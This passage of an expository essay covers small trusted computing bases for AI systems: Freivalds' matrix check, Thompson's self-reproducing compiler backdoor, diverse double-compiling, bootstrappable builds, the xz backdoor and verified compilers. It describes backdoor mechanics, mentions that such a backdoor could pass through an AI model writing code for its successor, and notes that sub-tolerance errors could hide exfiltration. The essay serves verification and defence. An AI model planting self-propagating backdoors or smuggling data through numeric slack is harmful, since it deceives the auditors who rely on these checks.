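# Small trusted kernels as a basis for assurance in AI training and inference

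## Trusted components, and what an AI software stack is made of

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is the set of parts whose failure could break a particular guarantee about the system, so different guarantees can have different TCBs. Suppose a hospital promises that only a patient's doctors can read the patient's file. The TCB for that promise includes the operating system, the processor, the login program and anything else that could leak the file. It does not include a calendar program on the same machine, as long as the operating system prevents that program from accessing the file.

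AI developers make promises, for example that a certain model produced a certain answer or that a training run followed a certain recipe. At present, an enormous amount of software and hardware has to work for such a promise to hold. How small could that amount become, and which parts would remain? Researchers in neighbouring fields have found partial answers by building proof checkers, compilers and operating systems around small trusted cores. Some of them have tried the same with machine-learning software.

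The word "trusted" misleads newcomers because it means only that the system relies on a part, which may still be full of bugs. A part is verified only when somebody has shown that it does its job, and most trusted parts of most computers have never been verified.

The case for keeping trusted parts small goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to keep the design as simple and small as possible, a rule they called economy of mechanism. Levchenko (2017) still showed students the page with their reason in *CSE 127*, a security course at the University of California, San Diego. A flaw that opens an unwanted path into a system goes unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't try unwanted paths. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which works only when there is little code to inspect.

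The term "trusted computing base" dates from 1979 or earlier. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report for the US Department of Defense, defined it as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms, and required that it check every access, protect itself from tampering and be open to verification. The department's rating criteria for secure computers, which engineers call the Orange Book, made the term standard in the 1980s. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine-checked proofs about software, credits the term to a 1981 paper by John Rushby, two years after Nibaldi's report.

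*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes how a small trusted core stops being small. Military systems of the time had a central program that enforced secrecy rules, one of which barred a highly classified program from altering less classified files. A print spooler had to read everybody's files, so it ran at the highest classification, but the rule prevented it from deleting less classified files after printing them. Once designers exempted the spooler from the rule, a proof about the central program was no longer enough, because the spooler could also break the rules. Rushby wrote that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove", because nobody had written down what an exempt program should satisfy.

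A specification is a formal statement of what a program should do. The specification for multiplying two matrices A and B is short: the entry in row i and column j of the result is the sum, over all k, of A's entry (i, k) times B's entry (k, j). To prove that a program meets its specification, people use a proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, which is a program for writing proofs that a machine can check. Most of a proof assistant helps with finding proofs, and bugs in that part do little harm because a small core re-checks the finished proof. Ringer and colleagues report that one such core, for proofs about machine code, has under 2,700 lines. A compiler must then translate the program into instructions for a chip, and a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one.

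The word "kernel" has three meanings in this field. A proof-checker kernel is the part of a proof assistant that alone decides whether to accept a proof. An operating-system kernel is the privileged program that separates other programs from one another. A GPU kernel is a routine that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. It is "small" only in that it does one job.

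### One multiplication, from Python to the chip

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a large language model. A researcher writes it as a few characters of Python, such as C = A @ B. A framework such as PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write models, looks up the operation, checks the shapes and number formats, reserves memory and picks a routine. For a plain multiplication, it usually calls a ready-made GPU kernel from the chip vendor's library (cuBLAS on NVIDIA hardware), but it may instead use a compiler to generate a new one. The driver then loads the kernel onto the GPU and queues the job, firmware (the software built into the device) schedules it, and the chip's arithmetic units multiply and add. Large training runs add a layer near the top that splits the matrices across thousands of GPUs. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole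 training stack at millions of lines of Python, C and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs.

The upper layers are open source, so anyone may legally inspect them, but their size makes this impractical. *Flashlight* (2022) counted about 1.8 million lines of code and 2,166 operators in PyTorch, and 1.3 million lines in TensorFlow. Flashlight itself, a deliberately small framework, has 60 operators. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) measured PyTorch's growth at about 0.4 million lines a year. If that pace has held, PyTorch is now roughly twice its 2022 size, though the two papers may have counted lines differently. *MiniTensor* (2026) lists download sizes of 887.9 MB for PyTorch 2.8.0 and 620.7 MB for TensorFlow 2.20.0.

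Source code is unavailable for much of the lower part of NVIDIA's stack. PyPI's *nvidia cublas* page offers version 13.4.1.1 of the cuBLAS library as a 404.9 MB file for ordinary Linux machines, with no source files, and NVIDIA's *Index of /compute/cublas/redist/libcublas/linux-x86_64* lists compressed archives of 762 to 906 MB. Much of that size is probably the same routines compiled repeatedly for different chips and matrix shapes, so it overstates the amount of human-written code. Because outsiders have only the binary, *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an attempt to strip unused code out of these libraries, treats source analysis of cuBLAS and its sister library cuDNN as impossible. NVIDIA does publish the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. The rest of the driver, the GPU's firmware and the final translator into machine code are closed binaries,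 and the chip design is secret. AMD, by contrast, publishes the source of rocBLAS, its counterpart to cuBLAS.

An inspector who had all the source code would still run into Rushby's problem, because GPU kernels seldom have a written specification. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) lists four behaviours that all fit the claim "this kernel supports FP8" (FP8 is an 8-bit number format). They differ in which FP8 variant they accept and in how precisely they keep running sums. Without a specification, none of the four counts as wrong, even though the results of any two differ by about 1% or more.

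The chip can fail as well. Veit cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, in which Meta attributed six interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no error signal. No proof about software would have caught those. Most users of AI also rent their hardware, so somebody else controls the driver, firmware and building. The blog post *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, whose author builds a related security product, reasonably concludes from this that a remote user needs evidence that the small trusted part is the one running, so shrinking it is not enough. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software it has loaded, is meant to supply that evidence.

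Training data and weights belong in the inventory too, although neither is code in the usual sense. The weights are the numbers that training produces. The biggest Llama 3 model has 405 billion of them, which at two bytes each fill 810 GB, about 900 times the size of PyTorch's download, and nobody can read them as a program. Whether they belong to the TCB depends on the promise being made. The promise "this answer came from this model" only requires identifying the weights exactly, which a short fingerprint can do, however good or bad the model is. If the promise is "this model gives safe medical advice", the weights and the data that shaped them are the most important trusted components, since a person who tampers with the data can change the model without changing any code. There is also no specification of safe medical advice to prove the model against. The techniques below mostly support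 promises about which model produced an answer.

### Three ways to trust less

An engineer who cannot inspect a component can still avoid relying on it blindly, for example by proving it correct once and for all. The component then drops out of the TCB, and its specification and the proof-checker kernel take its place. Ringer and colleagues list other things that stay in the TCB: formal models of parts such as the processor, which may differ from the real parts; parts with no model at all, such as the operating system; and the tools that check the proof. Proofs have also taken a lot of work. The first ones for a single operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years, and by 2014 that kernel's proofs ran to 480,000 lines of specifications and proof scripts. A proof holds only for the version that somebody proved, which is a problem for a framework that gains 400,000 lines a year.

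Another way is to leave the component unproved and check each of its outputs. Compiler researchers call this translation validation when the component is a translator. Rushby described an early case, a device for encrypting network traffic. The half that handled secret text contained too much software to verify, but it had to send packet headers to the network half over an unencrypted side channel. The designers put a simple "censor" on that channel, which passed only traffic that looked like legitimate headers. The censor was then the only software whose correctness mattered for secrecy. Output checking still works when the component is updated often, and it can catch hardware faults, which a proof about software cannot. But the check must take much less computation than the work itself, and such checks exist only for some kinds of work.

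The remaining way is to run independent implementations and compare their results, which requires no specification. Wen and colleagues, whose figures Veit reports, ran 87,840 small variants of real models on chips from five vendors. Results diverged from those on an NVIDIA H200 for 0.2% of the models on AMD's chip, 0.4% on Intel's, 5.1% on Huawei's and 14.1% on Apple's. The researchers traced the divergences to faulty operators on every platform, including one on the NVIDIA baseline. A mismatch therefore does not show which implementation is wrong, and the comparison misses any mistake that both share.

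### Freivalds' check

Matrix multiplication has a very good output check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose an untrusted GPU returns a matrix C, and its operator claims that C = AB. The checker picks a random column vector t of zeros and ones, computes Bt, and multiplies A by the result to get A(Bt). It also computes Ct. The two results must be equal if C = AB, so a difference shows that the claim is false.

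Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The checker compares A(Bt) with Ct, where t is a column of 0s and 1s. With t = (0, 1), A(Bt) is (22, 50) and Ct is (22, 51), so the checker detects the error. With t = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so it misses the error. It also detects the error with (1, 1) and misses it with (0, 0), so two of the four possible columns expose the error.

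*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short argument that the check misses an error with probability at most 1/2, whatever the error or the size of the matrix. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. With the other entries of t fixed, switching the k-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dt by exactly that nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. The two choices are equally likely, which gives the bound of 1/2. Repeating the check 20 times with fresh random columns lowers the probability of missing the error to at most 1 in 1,048,576.

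For n = 4096, ordinary multiplication of two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, or 1.4 × 10¹¹. One round of the check needs three products of a matrix and a column at 2n² operations each, about 10⁸ in total, so twenty rounds take only about a seventieth as many operations as the multiplication. If the checker runs on a separate machine, cuBLAS, the driver, the firmware and the GPU are no longer in the TCB for this one claim. The TCB then consists of a source of random numbers, a few lines of code and whatever runs them.

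There are conditions. The operator must hand over C before learning t, because anyone who knows t in advance can build a wrong C that passes. The checker also needs the matrices themselves. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that when a company keeps its weights secret and publishes only a commitment to them, a cryptographic fingerprint, an auditor has nothing to multiply. And the check saves nothing, as *Maverick* (2026) notes, when the job was a matrix times a single column to begin with, since checking then costs as much as computing. A chatbot that writes one word at a time for one user does mostly that. (A checker can win some of the saving back when the same weights serve many requests, by doing half the work once with a secret random vector and reusing it.)

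The more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes exact arithmetic. GPUs store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. Lu and colleagues show that adding 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1 gives 1 if the two large numbers are added first, but 0 if the 1 is first added to a large number and lost in rounding. In another example, a GPU computed the first row of a matrix product alone and then as part of the full product, and the two results differed by as much as 1,669. A GPU that did the work as specified would therefore routinely fail an exact check.

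One remedy is to convert everything to integers, where arithmetic is exact. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes this as the usual practice, but its own design also has the GPU compute exponentials, which are not generally integers. It instead uses random columns drawn from a normal distribution and accepts any mismatch below a tolerance calibrated on honest GPU runs. Veit calls tolerances circular when they merely copy the measured error of the implementation under test, and would derive them from the number format and the operation.

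Any tolerance lets some small errors through. Veit corrupted single entries of a product and ran 20 rounds of the check, which missed every error at or below half the detection threshold and caught every error at one and a half times the threshold. More rounds would not help catch the small ones. The operation count suggests that ten rounds at n = 4096 should add 0.7% to the multiplication time, but Veit measured 8.1% on an NVIDIA H100 and 14.3% on an AMD MI300X, because GPUs handle long thin matrices inefficiently. At n = 32,768 the H100 figure fell to 0.48%. Veit ran these checks on the same GPU that did the multiplying, which works well for catching faults but leaves the GPU and its libraries in the TCB.

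A dishonest operator could use errors below the tolerance to smuggle out information or hide extra computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes the need for a tolerance by reproducing the rounding itself. Its software, running on an ordinary processor, predicted the exact output bits of language models on four types of NVIDIA GPU. However, the checker has to repeat the whole computation for every output it examines, so it loses the thousandfold saving of Freivalds' check.

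## Thompson's compiler attack, double-compiling and building from a small seed

Freivalds' check takes a few lines of code, which can be read in a minute. But the machine runs an executable, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from those lines, and a malicious compiler could turn a correct check into one that accepts every matrix. Reading the compiler's source code isn't enough to rule this out, because an earlier compiler turned that source into the compiler now on the machine, and a malicious change can pass from one compiler executable to the next without appearing in source code again.

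### From Multics to Thompson's lecture

Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed this out in 1974, in a security evaluation of the time-sharing operating system Multics that the US Air Force published. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, call Multics the most secure operating system the industry offered at the time, and describe what they did to it besides looking for flaws. They planted "trap doors", hidden changes that let an intruder in, to see whether anybody would notice. One went into the development system at MIT, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, duly shipped it to a computer in the Pentagon. It came to light about a year after the report appeared, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. (As planted it was harmless, though one changed instruction would have armed it.)

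These trap doors sat in executables, so a customer could remove them by recompiling the system from source. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for that purpose. Karger and Schell saw that a trap door in the compiler could defeat this plan. Most of the core of Multics was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler itself. The compiler's trap door could therefore add trap doors to the operating system whenever somebody compiled it, and add itself to the compiler whenever somebody compiled that. The Orange Book later accounted for this threat. For its highest rating, A1, it required vendors to generate new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control. That protects a clean compiler from tampering, but it can't show that the compiler was clean to begin with.

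Karger and Schell only described the compiler trap door. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built one and explained it in his October 1983 Turing Award lecture. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" he could no longer find, and Karger and Schell sent him a copy.

Thompson's explanation starts with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for a vertical tab, a control character whose code is 11. Suppose the developers of a C compiler, itself written in C, want to add this notation. At first they have to put the number 11 in the compiler's source, because their existing compiler rejects `\v`. They compile that version and install it. They can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler translates it correctly. The source no longer contains the number 11, but the executable does, and every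 later version gets the number from the executable that compiled it.

An attacker can use the same process to insert malicious code. Thompson made two additions to the compiler. One detected the source code of the Unix login program and compiled in an extra password that opened any account. The other detected the source code of the compiler and inserted both additions. This required it to contain a copy of its own text, a technique programmers already knew from the classic puzzle of writing a program that prints itself. The attacker compiles the modified source once, installs the result and restores the clean source. Auditors can then read every line of the source code for the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong. If they recompile everything, the compiler reinserts both additions. The same loop exists in any tool that helps build its successor, including an AI model that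 writes code for the next one.

The attack takes little work. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023), whose author got the original code from Thompson, counts 99 lines plus a 20-line script and dates them to the year before June 1975. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to take a copy of the doctored compiler. After comparing many tellings of the story, research!rsc concludes that the group noticed something, although Wheeler (2009) wrote in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody ever detected the attack. A bug made the compiler one byte bigger each time it compiled itself, and the group eventually broke the loop and had a clean compiler again. Thompson said in 2023 that they never found out what it had been. Since it was a bug that gave the attack away, a more careful attacker might go unnoticed.

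Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out using computers. Later work has tried to find out how little of the code people can create themselves and still trust the whole.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler explains why the defences people tend to think of first are inadequate. Comparing a compiler's executable with its source by hand is infeasible because compilers are too big and change too often. Recompiling with one's own compiler only helps if that compiler is clean. Switching to an interpreted language moves the problem to the interpreter, which is itself compiled. Ordinary testing won't find an extra password that no tester types. The test that compiler developers like best also fails. GCC, the compiler behind most Linux software, builds itself, then builds itself again with the result, and its build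 script compares the two. A doctored compiler passes because it inserts the same malicious code into both copies.

In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a better test in a mailing-list post, and Wheeler developed it into a method called diverse double-compiling, with a proof and demonstrations. The tester needs the suspect compiler executable A, the source code S that its maker says it came from, and a compiler T from elsewhere. In the simplest case, A's maker used the compiler to build itself from S. This is common because the compiler then benefits from its own latest optimisations.

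The tester first compiles S with T, which produces a new compiler, X. X and A will be very different files, because T chooses different machine instructions, but if both are faithful translations of S, they do the same job. Wheeler compares this to using two C compilers to compile a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. The executables differ, but both print 4. Since a compiler's output is an executable, the tester now compiles S again, this time with X, and gets Y. If A is a faithful translation of S, Y must be identical to A, because A also produces A when it compiles S. The tester then compares Y with A, bit for bit.

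A never runs during this process, so malicious code inside it cannot interfere. T can be slow, and it can produce code for a different kind of chip. For example, X might run only on a Motorola 68000 and still emit x86 code, because S describes an x86 compiler. If A's maker built it with an older version of the compiler, the tester first compiles that older version's source with T, then compiles S with the result.

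This works only under several conditions. T must not contain a trigger that fires on this particular source and plants the same change. (Wheeler calls T the "trusted" compiler, meaning that there are good reasons for confidence in it, a stronger sense than the word usually has in this field.) T must also interpret the source language as S requires, including any non-standard extensions. The compiler that S describes must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, because a timestamp or random number in the output would spoil the comparison. The tester must know every option and setting that A's maker used. The machines that run the compilations and the program that compares the files must also be sound.

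Wheeler proved the method's logic with Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, after his hand-written proofs turned out to overlook that the compilations might run in different environments. The main theorem assumes that T translates the older source accurately, and that the compiler this source describes translates S accurately. If Y then equals A, A always behaves as S specifies. A companion theorem shows that Y and A are always equal if A's maker built it from S in the stated way, with uncorrupted tools and a deterministic compiler. A mismatch therefore means that some assumption is false, though the theorem doesn't identify which one. The last theorem lets the tester replace an assumption about the compiler that built A with one about the compiler before it, which may be easier to check.

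The proofs settle the reasoning and leave the premises alone. No theorem shows that T is free of a matching trigger.

### What happened when Wheeler tried it

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler 2010, first presented in 2005) reports that the executables did not match at first, and that finding out why took a long search. There were two causes, neither malicious. Because of a bug in how tcc converted small numbers, a tcc compiled by itself sometimes used a six-byte form of an instruction where a tcc compiled by GCC used a three-byte form with the same effect. tcc also stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve-byte slots without clearing the two spare bytes, so whatever was in memory ended up in the output. With both problems patched, the executables matched exactly.

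The test was weak evidence about tcc, because GCC had built the ancestor of the tcc under test and also served as the independent compiler. A trigger in GCC could have affected both sides of the comparison. The test did show that a bit-for-bit match is achievable with a real compiler, and that small bugs are enough to prevent it.

Wheeler tested the method against an actual attack using two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one with a Thompson-style change. Both could rebuild themselves from the clean source, and both compiled an ordinary test program correctly. Double-compiling produced a file identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which a correct compiler does not need.

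GCC was harder to check. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried the GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. They gave up, even with help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, because it had not recorded everything that went into the build. Wheeler then built a fresh GCC 3.0.4 and tested it with Intel's compiler, icc 11.0. He used such an old GCC because icc had trouble compiling several newer versions. GCC stored the name of the build directory inside the executable, so both builds had to use the same name, but the files still differed. After another long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build scripts skipped a step described in the documentation. They never rebuilt one library with the new compiler, so the finished GCC contained output from two compilers. After he corrected the scripts, the files matched.

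This was a serious result for a compiler of that size, but Wheeler left the assembler, the linker, the C library and the operating system out of the test. He had also built the GCC under test himself, and he never checked a C compiler that people had downloaded. His paper quotes a 2004 message to GCC's mailing list, whose writer guessed that "we all sorta hope someone else is doing" such checks.

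### How much a match is worth

The standard objection to double-compiling, made in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (Silva and Pereira, 2025), is that both compilers may be corrupt. That is true, but Wheeler replies that each repetition with another independent compiler gives the attacker one more organisation to break into, and that the tester can choose compilers that are hard to corrupt. A compiler much older than A would need a trigger for a program that did not exist when the compiler was written, provided the tester takes the compiler from its original disks and not from a download that somebody may have altered. Since T has to compile only one program and can be slow, a small and simple compiler will do, ideally one with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Wheeler's comparison of the resulting evidence to proof in a court of law seems about right.

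Another objection comes from experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had different programmers write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. That ought to worry anyone who relies on independent implementations, including people who run several proof checkers on one proof. Wheeler answers that double-compiling is meant to detect self-copying backdoors. Two teams may well misread the same difficult paragraph of a language standard, but they won't both write such a backdoor by accident. Double-compiling can still miss honest bugs that T and A share, since it was never meant to find them.

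A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source, but the source can still be malicious. Anyone who wants to know whether a compiler is safe still has to read all the relevant source, though not the machine code, which is harder for people to follow. Wheeler describes an attacker who gets malicious code into the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3. If the maker used version 2 to build version 3, the executable of version 3 may still carry the attack. An auditor who double-compiled version 1 and read the source of version 3 would miss it. Auditors can avoid this by running the test on every release.

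Silva and Pereira want to avoid the need for an independent compiler. They compute one number from the source and another from the machine-level program, and check that the two agree. The numbers come from a coding scheme that Kurt Gödel used in logic, in which the position of each symbol selects a prime and the kind of symbol gives the exponent. If a has the code 4, the plus sign 3 and b 7, then the expression a + b becomes 2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷, or 33,750,000. Since every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, any change to the program changes the number. Their compiler, Charon, handles a subset of C without pointer arithmetic. The method requires the machine-level program to contain the same statements as the source in the same order, but most of what optimising compilers do is change the statements or their order. Optimised GPU code would therefore fail the check even if nobody had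 tampered with it.

### From 357 bytes to a whole system

Wheeler's trouble with Fedora was part of a wider problem. In 2009, people who had a Linux program's source and the distributor's executable often had no practical way to tell whether one had come from the other. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Making a build reproducible is mostly tedious work, such as removing timestamps and directory names and recording exact versions. Outsiders can then check a distributor by building the program themselves. If an intruder tampers with the distributor's build server, its output will stop matching theirs.

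But if everybody uses the same doctored compiler, everybody gets the same doctored file, and comparing copies won't reveal the tampering. A related movement, bootstrappable builds, therefore aims to build every tool from source, including the compiler, starting from a bootstrap seed, an executable small enough for a person to check by hand.

GNU Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution, has taken this furthest in everyday use. According to *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018), Guix, like other distributions, started from about 250 MB of ready-made executables that nobody could realistically inspect: a shell, the usual command-line tools, GCC and the C library. Guix's developers then replaced GCC, its companion tools and the C library with much smaller programs. Guix reported that this removed about 120 MB, roughly half. A further round in 2020 reduced the executables to a quarter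 of their original size. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), also from Guix, then announced a collection of more than 22,000 packages built up from a single 357-byte program.

That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips any comments and writes out the corresponding bytes. The digits 58, for instance, become the byte that makes an x86 processor take a value off its stack. Guix's manual argues that the seed counts as source code, because its source file is simply the same bytes written as digits, with comments explaining each instruction. An auditor can look up the 714 digits in the processor's manual, which is tedious but feasible. (The program that displays them could misreport them. Wheeler notes that Thompson had also doctored the tool for inspecting executables, so a careful auditor would use several unrelated machines.)

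Each tool then builds a slightly more capable one. Hex0 builds hex1 and hex2, which let a programmer refer to places in the code by name instead of counting bytes. Simple assemblers follow, which accept readable names for instructions, and then a compiler for a small part of C. That leads to M2-Planet, a somewhat better C compiler, which can build GNU Mes. Mes combines a Scheme interpreter, written in about 5,000 lines of plain C, with a C compiler that runs on the interpreter. Mes builds tcc, the compiler from Wheeler's first experiment. Tcc builds GCC 2.95.3, a version from around 2000, which leads through GCC 4.9.4 to current compilers and the software people build with them.

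The detour through old software is unavoidable because newer compilers can only be built with other fairly recent compilers. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013, and tcc handles only C. The GNU C library has needed Python since 2018. The situation in 2023 was worse for RISC-V, a newer family of processors. GCC only gained support for it in version 7.5.0, long after the switch to C++, so volunteers had to add that support to the older GCC 4.6.5. According to the Guix project, GNU had much of this working in the early 1990s, but the knowledge of how to do it was later lost.

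The 357-byte figure also excludes the driver, the program that starts each step of the chain, as Guix acknowledges. In 2023 the driver was a prebuilt 25 MiB executable of Guile, a larger Scheme interpreter, which made it about 73,000 times the size of the seed. The driver does none of the compiling, but a malicious one could swap files between steps. Guix's developers planned to reduce its role, and at that time the chain worked only on x86 machines. Volunteers have built a comparable chain for Nix, another package manager, from a 357-byte seed up to GCC on 32-bit x86.

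The trusted computing base of a Guix system is far larger than its 357-byte seed. Every compiler in the chain shapes the next one, so a malicious line in the source of GCC 2.95.3 could affect everything built after it, as in Wheeler's example of an attack that comes and goes between versions. GCC alone runs to millions of lines. But the part of the chain that exists only as machine code has shrunk to almost nothing, so an auditor with enough patience could now, in principle, read the code of everything used to build a program.

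### The kernel, the hardware and the source

All the tools in this chain run under an operating-system kernel, usually Linux, which loads every file and could alter any of them. Guix listed the Linux kernel among the "daunting tasks ahead", and another volunteer project, live-bootstrap, has since made progress on it. Live-bootstrap can start on a bare machine with a tiny kernel, also written in hexadecimal, use that to build a small Unix-like kernel called Fiwix, and use Fiwix to build Linux. The firmware that starts the machine still comes from the manufacturer.

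The processor sits below the kernel, and Thompson warned that malicious changes get harder to detect the lower they sit. He said a well-made one in a processor's microcode (the built-in instructions that control how it works) would be almost impossible to find. Double-compiling is hard to apply to chips because, as Wheeler points out, it depends on an easy test of whether two things are identical, and no such test exists for chips. A tester can still run the chain on processors from different manufacturers and compare the files. A malicious chip that altered the files would then go unnoticed only if another company's chip altered them in the same way.

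An attacker can also plant a backdoor through a project's source code, without compromising a compiler, a kernel or a chip. This happened in 2024 to xz, a small open-source compression library included in most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to xz for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in February and March 2024 released two versions with a backdoor, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it was only in the release archives that distributors build from, not in the repository, where reviewers tend to look. On some distributions, the compiled library let the holder of a secret key get in through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second too long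 and investigated. He published his findings on 29 March, before the backdoored versions had reached the stable releases of the big distributions.

Neither double-compiling nor a chain of builds from a 357-byte seed would have found the backdoor, because every compiler involved worked correctly. Two distributors who built version 5.6.1 reproducibly would have produced matching copies of the backdoored library. But some of the habits behind these methods would have helped. Building from the repository instead of the release archive would have left out the script. People who object on principle to unreadable files in a build would also have objected to the test files, which were binary data that reviewers had no practical way to read. The bootstrappable-builds movement had spent years removing such files from compilers, but hardly anybody worried about one in a compression library's test folder.

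The xz case also shows that a patient attacker with a plausible identity has easier ways to subvert a computer system than Thompson's elegant attack. Defending against Thompson's attack makes most sense for people who already protect their source code well, since otherwise an attacker can use one of the easier methods.

### PyTorch and the GPU

For AI software, the chain of builds from source covers roughly the code that runs on the CPU and breaks off near the GPU code. Guix includes a CPU version of PyTorch built from source, which therefore traces back to the same seed as the rest of the distribution. Most researchers instead install the prebuilt binary from PyPI. Someone who compiles PyTorch themselves is unlikely to reproduce that file because, as Wheeler found with Fedora, the compiler, options, library versions and perhaps even the directory names would all have to match.

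Training and running large models takes GPUs, and on NVIDIA's GPUs outsiders can build only part of the software from source. They can compile PyTorch's own GPU kernels, but the result still depends on NVIDIA's closed translator, libraries, driver and firmware. The cuBLAS package alone is bigger than the 250 MB of unexplained executables that Guix's developers set out to eliminate in 2018. An attacker wouldn't need Thompson's trick to hide a change in these closed components, because the trick hides changes from people who read the source, and outsiders can't read this source.

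AMD publishes the source of most of its software above the driver. In January 2024 it contributed more than a hundred packages to a Guix collection for scientific computing, so that this software can be built from source. The GPU's firmware is still a closed binary and can't be built this way, but the unreadable part of the stack is far smaller than on NVIDIA's hardware. The benefit is limited because most large models are trained on NVIDIA's hardware.

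NVIDIA could improve matters without publishing anything. Wheeler suggests that a widely trusted organisation could receive a company's source code in confidence, run the test and publish only the fingerprints of the executables that passed. For NVIDIA's translator, the independent compiler wouldn't need to support GPUs. It would only have to compile the language the translator is written in, which is probably C++, and there are several C++ compilers to choose from. Recording every detail of the build would be harder, and Wheeler was unable to do this at Fedora. Outsiders would then know that the translator corresponds to source code the organisation has seen, but they would have to trust the organisation's account of what that code does.

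Auditors can check some claims without seeing the closed software's source code. For example, an auditor who runs Freivalds' check on a separate machine doesn't have to rely on cuBLAS, and can compile the checking program with a compiler built up from the 357-byte seed.

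## Two verified compilers: CompCert and CakeML

An auditor who builds a compiler from a 357-byte seed knows which source code it came from, but that source code can still have bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes one in the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1. The test function stores 1 in one variable and 255 in another and returns whether the 1 is larger. When compiled with this GCC, it returned true, even with optimisation turned off. Freivalds' check also ends in a comparison, so a bug of this kind could make a correct checking program accept a wrong matrix.

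A verified compiler has a machine-checked proof that rules out such mistakes under stated assumptions. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Xavier Leroy traces the idea to a 1967 proof about a compiler that handled only arithmetic expressions. Leroy's compiler, CompCert, has been public since 2008 and handles almost all of C. CakeML compiles a functional language of the same name, and its proof also covers the compiler's own machine code.

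### CompCert's theorem

Leroy defines a program's behaviour, B, as what can be observed from outside: its inputs and outputs in order, and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. S ⇓ B means that the source program S can have behaviour B, and C ⇓ B means the same for the compiled program C.

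The simplest goal would be to prove that S and C have exactly the same behaviours, but good compilers break this rule. The C language lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates some expressions, so the compiled program may have fewer possible behaviours than the source. A compiler may also delete a division whose result the program never uses. If that was a division by zero, S goes wrong and C doesn't. Leroy allows for both cases with a weaker property, in which "S safe" means that S cannot go wrong:

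S safe ⇒ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

Everything the compiled program can do is then something the source program could have done. In the 2009 version of CompCert, the source language had a fixed order of evaluation, so a program with given inputs had exactly one behaviour. The arrow between C ⇓ B and S ⇓ B can then point the other way, which makes the proof easier because it can follow the source program step by step. If Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepted S and produced C, and Wrong is the set of behaviours that go wrong, the semantic preservation theorem is:

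∀S, C and B ∉ Wrong: (Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B) ⇒ C ⇓ B

Any property proved about the inputs and outputs of a safe source program also holds for the compiled program. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that compilation will succeed. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover running time, so compiled code could leak a secret through how long it takes to run.

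The condition that B is not in Wrong matters because the 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, by Yang and colleagues' count. They describe how programmers tidying up the code of Native Client, Google's system for confining untrusted programs, introduced a shift of a 32-bit number by 32 places, which C leaves undefined. The compiler was therefore free to do anything, and it removed a security check. A semantic preservation theorem wouldn't have helped, since the source program had already gone wrong. CompCert defines some operations that the standard leaves undefined, such as overflow in signed addition. For the rest, somebody has to show separately that the source program never performs them.

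### Following a program through each pass

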